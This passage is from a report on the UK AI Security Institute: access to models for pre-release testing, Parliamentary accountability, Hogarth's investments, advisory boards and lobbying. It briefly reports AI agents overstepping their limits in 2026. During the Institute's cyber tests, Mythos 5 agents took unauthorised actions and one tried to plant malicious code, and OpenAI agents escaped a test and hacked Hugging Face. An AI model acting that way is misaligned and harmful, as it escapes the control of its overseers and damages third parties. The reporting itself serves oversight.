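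They wanted legal powers to compel access to models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. They also wrote, relying on "recent reporting", that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access requested. That reporting matches Politico's, so their claim should not count as separate confirmation.

### The government's reply

A Labour government replied in January 2025, 14 months after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). According to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, the government said work was continuing on access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment. The government also promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing and strengthen its role in "leading voluntary collaboration", but that role does not include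 a power to demand models.

Wiggin and SCL both summarised the reply, but neither reports an answer to any of the committee's specific questions. Their summaries don't mention a list of models tested or withheld, any findings, any changes made or declined, or any company that had refused.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the American standards agency, describes a joint test by the British and American institutes before Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. Politico had listed Anthropic among the companies yet to give access, but its list was out of date within about six months. The two institutes had the model only for "a limited period". Looking back on its first year, the AI Security Institute said it had carried out "several pre-deployment tests", but did not give a number.

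### Access in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Institute got deeper access to some models than Clifford had asked for. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent using unreleased versions. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. The Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes, the kind of change Clark had asked about. In September, Anthropic said that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, and that their findings had also led to changes in its defences.

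In January 2026, ministers were asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models tested or access granted. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, much as Donelan had.

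He was more open in evidence to Parliament on 8 July, when he said the Institute was getting pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That was a clear improvement on April 2024, although the list did not include Meta or xAI.

On 10 September, Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Only selected American organisations could use the model, because others might misuse its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The same restriction had applied to Mythos 5, which the Institute did test, so it does not explain Anthropic's decision.

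In July, agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions during the Institute's cyber evaluations, and one tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The Institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations, but Ticong left open whether this was why it withheld Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office said the Institute continued to "collaborate closely" with the company.

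Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that the Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credited the Institute in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but warned that its early access was under threat because it still depended on the companies' goodwill.

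### The law that has not appeared

Before it took office, Labour promised to close this gap by requiring companies to submit new models for independent safety tests before release, UKTN (2023) reported on the summit's second day. In government, it described the plan less specifically. Like the reply to the committee, a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament in early 2025 promised binding rules for the leading developers. That summer, Feryal Clark, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was asked whether testing would become mandatory and replied that the government would bring forward AI legislation.

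No such law has appeared. Westminster Brief records that on 20 May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She said pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that existing law already covered a number of them. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI Bill was, Narayan talked about the government's progress on its plan for AI and growth.

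Pressure for a law increased as the Institute lost access. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which included the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps. The AI Security Institute did not ask for compulsion, and said in October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

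In early December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he told the BBC that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had expected companies to accept testing in order to reach a market of nearly 70 million people. The risk Reynolds described is real, because the leading developers are mostly American and could release their models elsewhere first. But Britain's voluntary system had not prevented this either. In September, neither British testers nor British customers had access to Mythos 5.1.

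## To whom the Taskforce and the Institute answered

The Institute was a unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament set out its duties. On 9 May 2024, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in a written answer in the House of Lords that the Institute reported directly to the Secretary of State, who would update Parliament "in the usual way". He said it would publish its findings where appropriate, allowing for proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

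At first, Hogarth had also reported to the Prime Minister. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September that when he took the job, the Prime Minister said to him, "You report to me and the Secretary of State" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Camrose mentioned only the Secretary of State.

In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the chair of the same Lords committee, Donelan (2023) justified the Institute partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI. The public depended on her for much of that accountability, because she ran the department that housed the Institute and also told Parliament about its work. When Clark asked in April 2024 which unreleased models the Institute had tested, she withheld the answer.

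The Institute published a good deal. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023 that the department wanted to do as much as possible in the open, and pointed to the Taskforce's two progress reports and the founding paper. A third progress report and test results for five public models followed. Mian admitted that much of the early research shown at the summit had not been peer reviewed. The department withheld the names of unreleased models, the most sensitive test results and, for 16 months, details of how it had handled Hogarth's investments.

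### Who ran the Institute

Mian had conceded to Butler that the Institute was not fully operational. Five weeks later, Long Bailey asked Donelan when it would be, and when it would have a management team. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Hogarth was continuing as chair and had an expert advisory panel, including Bengio and Keast-Butler, but she did not name anyone who managed the Institute day to day. Hogarth had told the Lords that he was doing the chair's job on top of his existing one. By 2025 the role of chair took ten days a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a list of public appointments.

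Camrose had given more detail a fortnight earlier. He told the Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November that the Institute had been setting up its team and was in the process of appointing a chief executive, so the answer to Long Bailey was probably "not yet".

Camrose also gave the Lords a budget figure that Mian had not given Butler. He thought the Institute would have about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, provided it kept showing its value. Most of this would go on people, with some for computing and secure premises. His figure would fit the promise to continue the 2024–25 budget if that year had the larger share of the original £100 million, which covered two years. Baroness Harding, who had thought the budget was £100 million a year, asked how much would go on staff and computing respectively. Camrose had offered to send a breakdown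 in writing.

### The private showing

Butler asked Mian whether the committee could see the demonstrations the Institute had given at the summit, in private if necessary. Mian said he would reply later. On 13 December, Donelan invited the members to a private showing in the new year.

It is unclear whether the showing took place. In its final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed its visits abroad but no showing by the Institute, though a private one might have gone unrecorded. A private showing would have helped members understand what the tests involved, but they could not have used it to tell the public much about the results.

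### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth was an investor in AI companies, including some whose work fell within the Taskforce's scope. The UK government acknowledged this when it announced his appointment in June 2023, and said he had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked Hogarth in September how this was going. He said he and Munby had gone through every investment and worked out which were within the Taskforce's scope and what to do about them. Selling the shares had been "reasonably expensive", and he saw "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable holdings for an unpaid job. He did not name the companies in that answer, but the department later disclosed that one was Stability AI, whose head of public policy had been giving evidence beside him.

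Stowell thought that publishing the steps Hogarth had taken would protect him, and said she might write to the Secretary of State to suggest it. Hogarth welcomed the idea, but said the companies' handling of the sales was a reason to wait until the sales were finished. Stowell wrote to the department on 22 September. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that the statement was "commercially sensitive" and should not be made public. She offered to meet Stowell instead. In late November, Stowell thanked her for their continuing discussions.

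Long Bailey raised the matter in the Commons committee on 13 December. Donelan began by defending the appointment of people with interests in the industry. She said people claimed that everyone who truly understood the most advanced AI would fit into one train carriage. She argued that experts who knew both industry and academia would have some conflicts, because "otherwise, they would have nothing to do with AI".

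Munby then explained that the department had defined the Taskforce's scope, and Hogarth had agreed to sell all his holdings within that scope at their value on the day of his appointment, so he could not profit from anything that happened to those companies while he was chair. Munby had personally gone through every line of Hogarth's portfolio with him. Officials were applying a similar process to other members of the team, depending on how much influence each had over policy.

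Long Bailey asked whether the department would publish a declaration of interests for the leadership. Munby said the department would not usually go beyond the normal rules for civil servants and public appointments. She added that she might provide more detail once Hogarth had sold the shares, but that regular updates on large stakes in private companies could move the market.

Long Bailey concluded that MPs would "just have to take your word for it". Munby replied that this was "ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works".

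Clark then observed that Hogarth was unpaid, and Munby confirmed it. Clark's point was fair to Hogarth, who was losing money by taking the job. But an unpaid chair has to earn a living elsewhere, and Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm.

Donelan gave a good reason to appoint somebody like Hogarth but did not explain why MPs could not see the terms. If nearly every expert has a conflict of interest, it matters more that outsiders can check how the department handles each conflict. Munby's argument about the market was better, but it applied only until the sales were complete.

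The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology eventually published the details in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Four of his investments had fallen directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold his shares in the first three at June 2023 prices, along with a stake in Faculty, which was outside the scope. The department did not list Stability AI as sold, but said he had arranged to receive no personal gain from it. This differed slightly from Munby's account, as she had told MPs that he would sell everything within the scope.

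Hogarth had also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests. At Plural, he would take no part in investment decisions about companies directly within the Institute's scope.

The declaration largely supports what Munby told the committee. It also shows that Long Bailey was right to ask, because Anthropic was one of the nine developers in the summit's testing agreement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published it on 18 October 2024, ten months after her questions and nearly five months after Clark left Parliament. The declaration still did not name all of Hogarth's other investments, so MPs must continue to take the department's word that these were outside the Institute's scope.

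### The abolished advisory board

Metcalfe asked Mian in November 2023 why the government was disbanding some of the bodies that advised it on AI. Mian described the many ways the department drew on outside expertise, including the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Centre, a group of officials and outside experts, was behind the voluntary standard on algorithms that Clark had criticised earlier in the hearing.

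At the end, Clark returned to this board and said the committee understood that the government had abolished it. Mian agreed, and when Clark asked why, he said he thought it was simply because the members' terms had ended. Clark replied, "When people's appointments come to an end, it is normal to replace them," but did not pursue the matter because Clifford had to catch a train.

Camrose gave the Lords a fuller explanation three weeks later. He said the government had ended both this board and the AI Council, another group of outside advisers, because their terms had expired and quarterly meetings were too slow. Officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last. The department now had a pool of experts, including former council members, whom it could consult individually or together.

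This may well be quicker, and Camrose was careful to say that the council's members had done valuable work. But the arrangement also gives officials more control, because they decide when to consult the pool and on what. A board that meets regularly can raise subjects the department has not asked about.

The Lords were also concerned about the Taskforce's own board. In September, Harding told Hogarth that it included no ethicist and nobody from civic society. Hogarth asked for patience, since he was 11 weeks into the job and had started with national security because the risks there seemed most urgent. He also pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP on the board, as someone with a different point of view. In November, the Bishop of Leeds asked whether the Institute had any ethicists, and Camrose did not know. Sam Cannicott, one of his officials, said that a couple of people from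 the abolished board, including Rumman Chowdhury, were now closely involved with the Institute.

### Lobbying by large companies

Clark asked Donelan in December how her department coped with lobbying. He said the largest AI companies inevitably had many times more people working to influence the government than the government had available to respond, and many times more than the smallest companies had. Earlier in the hearing, Munby had told Stringer that about 120 of the department's roughly 2,000 staff worked in dedicated AI teams.

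Donelan said the department had recruited people from civil society and smaller businesses, and consulted both regularly. She said ministers and officials were also careful about how they divided their time. She had already denied that the government was "pulling up the drawbridge" against smaller competitors, and said that some businesses at the summit had only five employees. She did not offer the committee any way to check this, such as a record of whom her AI teams met.

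Clark did not press her for one. He said he knew some of the people working for her team, and that the department had an "impressive record" of bringing excellent people from the private sector into public service. The Institute needed them. Hogarth had told the Lords that when he arrived, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of his PhD to advise Donelan. The private sector was offering some of the people he wanted ten times what the government could pay. But a body that recruits many of its experts from the industry it tests also needs a good answer to Clark's question.

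Clifford had given part of an answer in November, when Fletcher worried that safety rules would leave the market to big developers. He disagreed with commentators who saw the summit as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. He said the summit's approach was that companies building unusually powerful systems should face unusual scrutiny, while small firms did not have to give anyone access to their models. That answers the complaint that the large companies had designed the system to burden their rivals, but it does not address the imbalance in lobbying that Clark described.

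### What the two committees recommended

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee went further than Clark's in addressing the danger of regulatory capture. According to Burges Salmon, one of the ten core recommendations in its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2 February 2024), was that the government must introduce "enhanced governance and transparency measures" in both DSIT and the Institute to guard against it.

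Clark's committee was much warmer about the Institute in May. It praised the Institute's "impressive and growing team" and wanted the next government to keep letting the Institute recruit the people it needed. The committee asked for openness about testing. Members had asked about conflicts of interest, advisory boards and lobbying, but neither the report's summary nor its recommendations on the Institute mentioned any of these.

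The committee credited the Institute with a "decisive role" in regulation and treated this purely as an achievement. Donelan had told the Lords, more modestly, that the Institute would provide "key foundational insights". Both descriptions could be true, because advice can be decisive even when somebody else makes the decision. But such influence was also a reason to scrutinise the Institute more closely, since Parliament had never set out its powers and duties in law, as it had for regulators.

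### Statutory footing and a new name

According to SCL, the government promised in January 2025 to put the Institute on a statutory footing. This could have changed the arrangement that Camrose described, because an Act could define the Institute's purpose and require it to report to Parliament. But no such Act has followed.

Because no Act fixed the Institute's purpose, ministers could change its name and emphasis by announcement. They had already renamed the body twice by November 2023, as Harding pointed out to Camrose, and in February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute. On 24 February the government said that the Institute would take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, and would share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

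That October, ministers were asked whether they would give the Institute binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply that the Institute was committed to "rigorous, scientific research" into the most serious emerging risks, such as cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Her examples did not include bias, although it had been one of the Institute's first priorities in 2023 and Clark had got Clifford to agree that it was a safety risk.

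Hogarth's last term as chair ended on 9 December 2025.

### Onwurah's letter

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee in the current Parliament, returned to several of these questions on 4 September 2026. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), went to Narayan, who by then attended Cabinet and held posts in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

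She began with an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether that was adequate. She also asked how confident the government was in developers' own tests before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The letter did not mention the Institute's own incident that month, in which agents it was testing took unauthorised actions outside the test.

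The rest of the letter was about Clifford. He now chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI, and had been the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Onwurah wrote that Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role and that he intended to stay at ARIA, which she said created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this, and how it would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information he learned at ARIA. She wanted a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it.

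In 2023, Clifford described to Clark's committee the summit's testing agreement, which Anthropic and other companies had joined. Butler asked him at the time whether he would like to work for the Institute. Clifford said he would support it in whatever way it asked, as long as this was consistent with his responsibilities to his shareholders.

Clifford's case is harder to manage than Hogarth's because he would be working for Anthropic while he chaired a public body, whereas Hogarth could sell his shares in the company. Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having somebody step back from particular decisions. Long Bailey had not asked Munby that question, and Munby had told her only how the department managed conflicts, not when it would refuse an appointment because of one.
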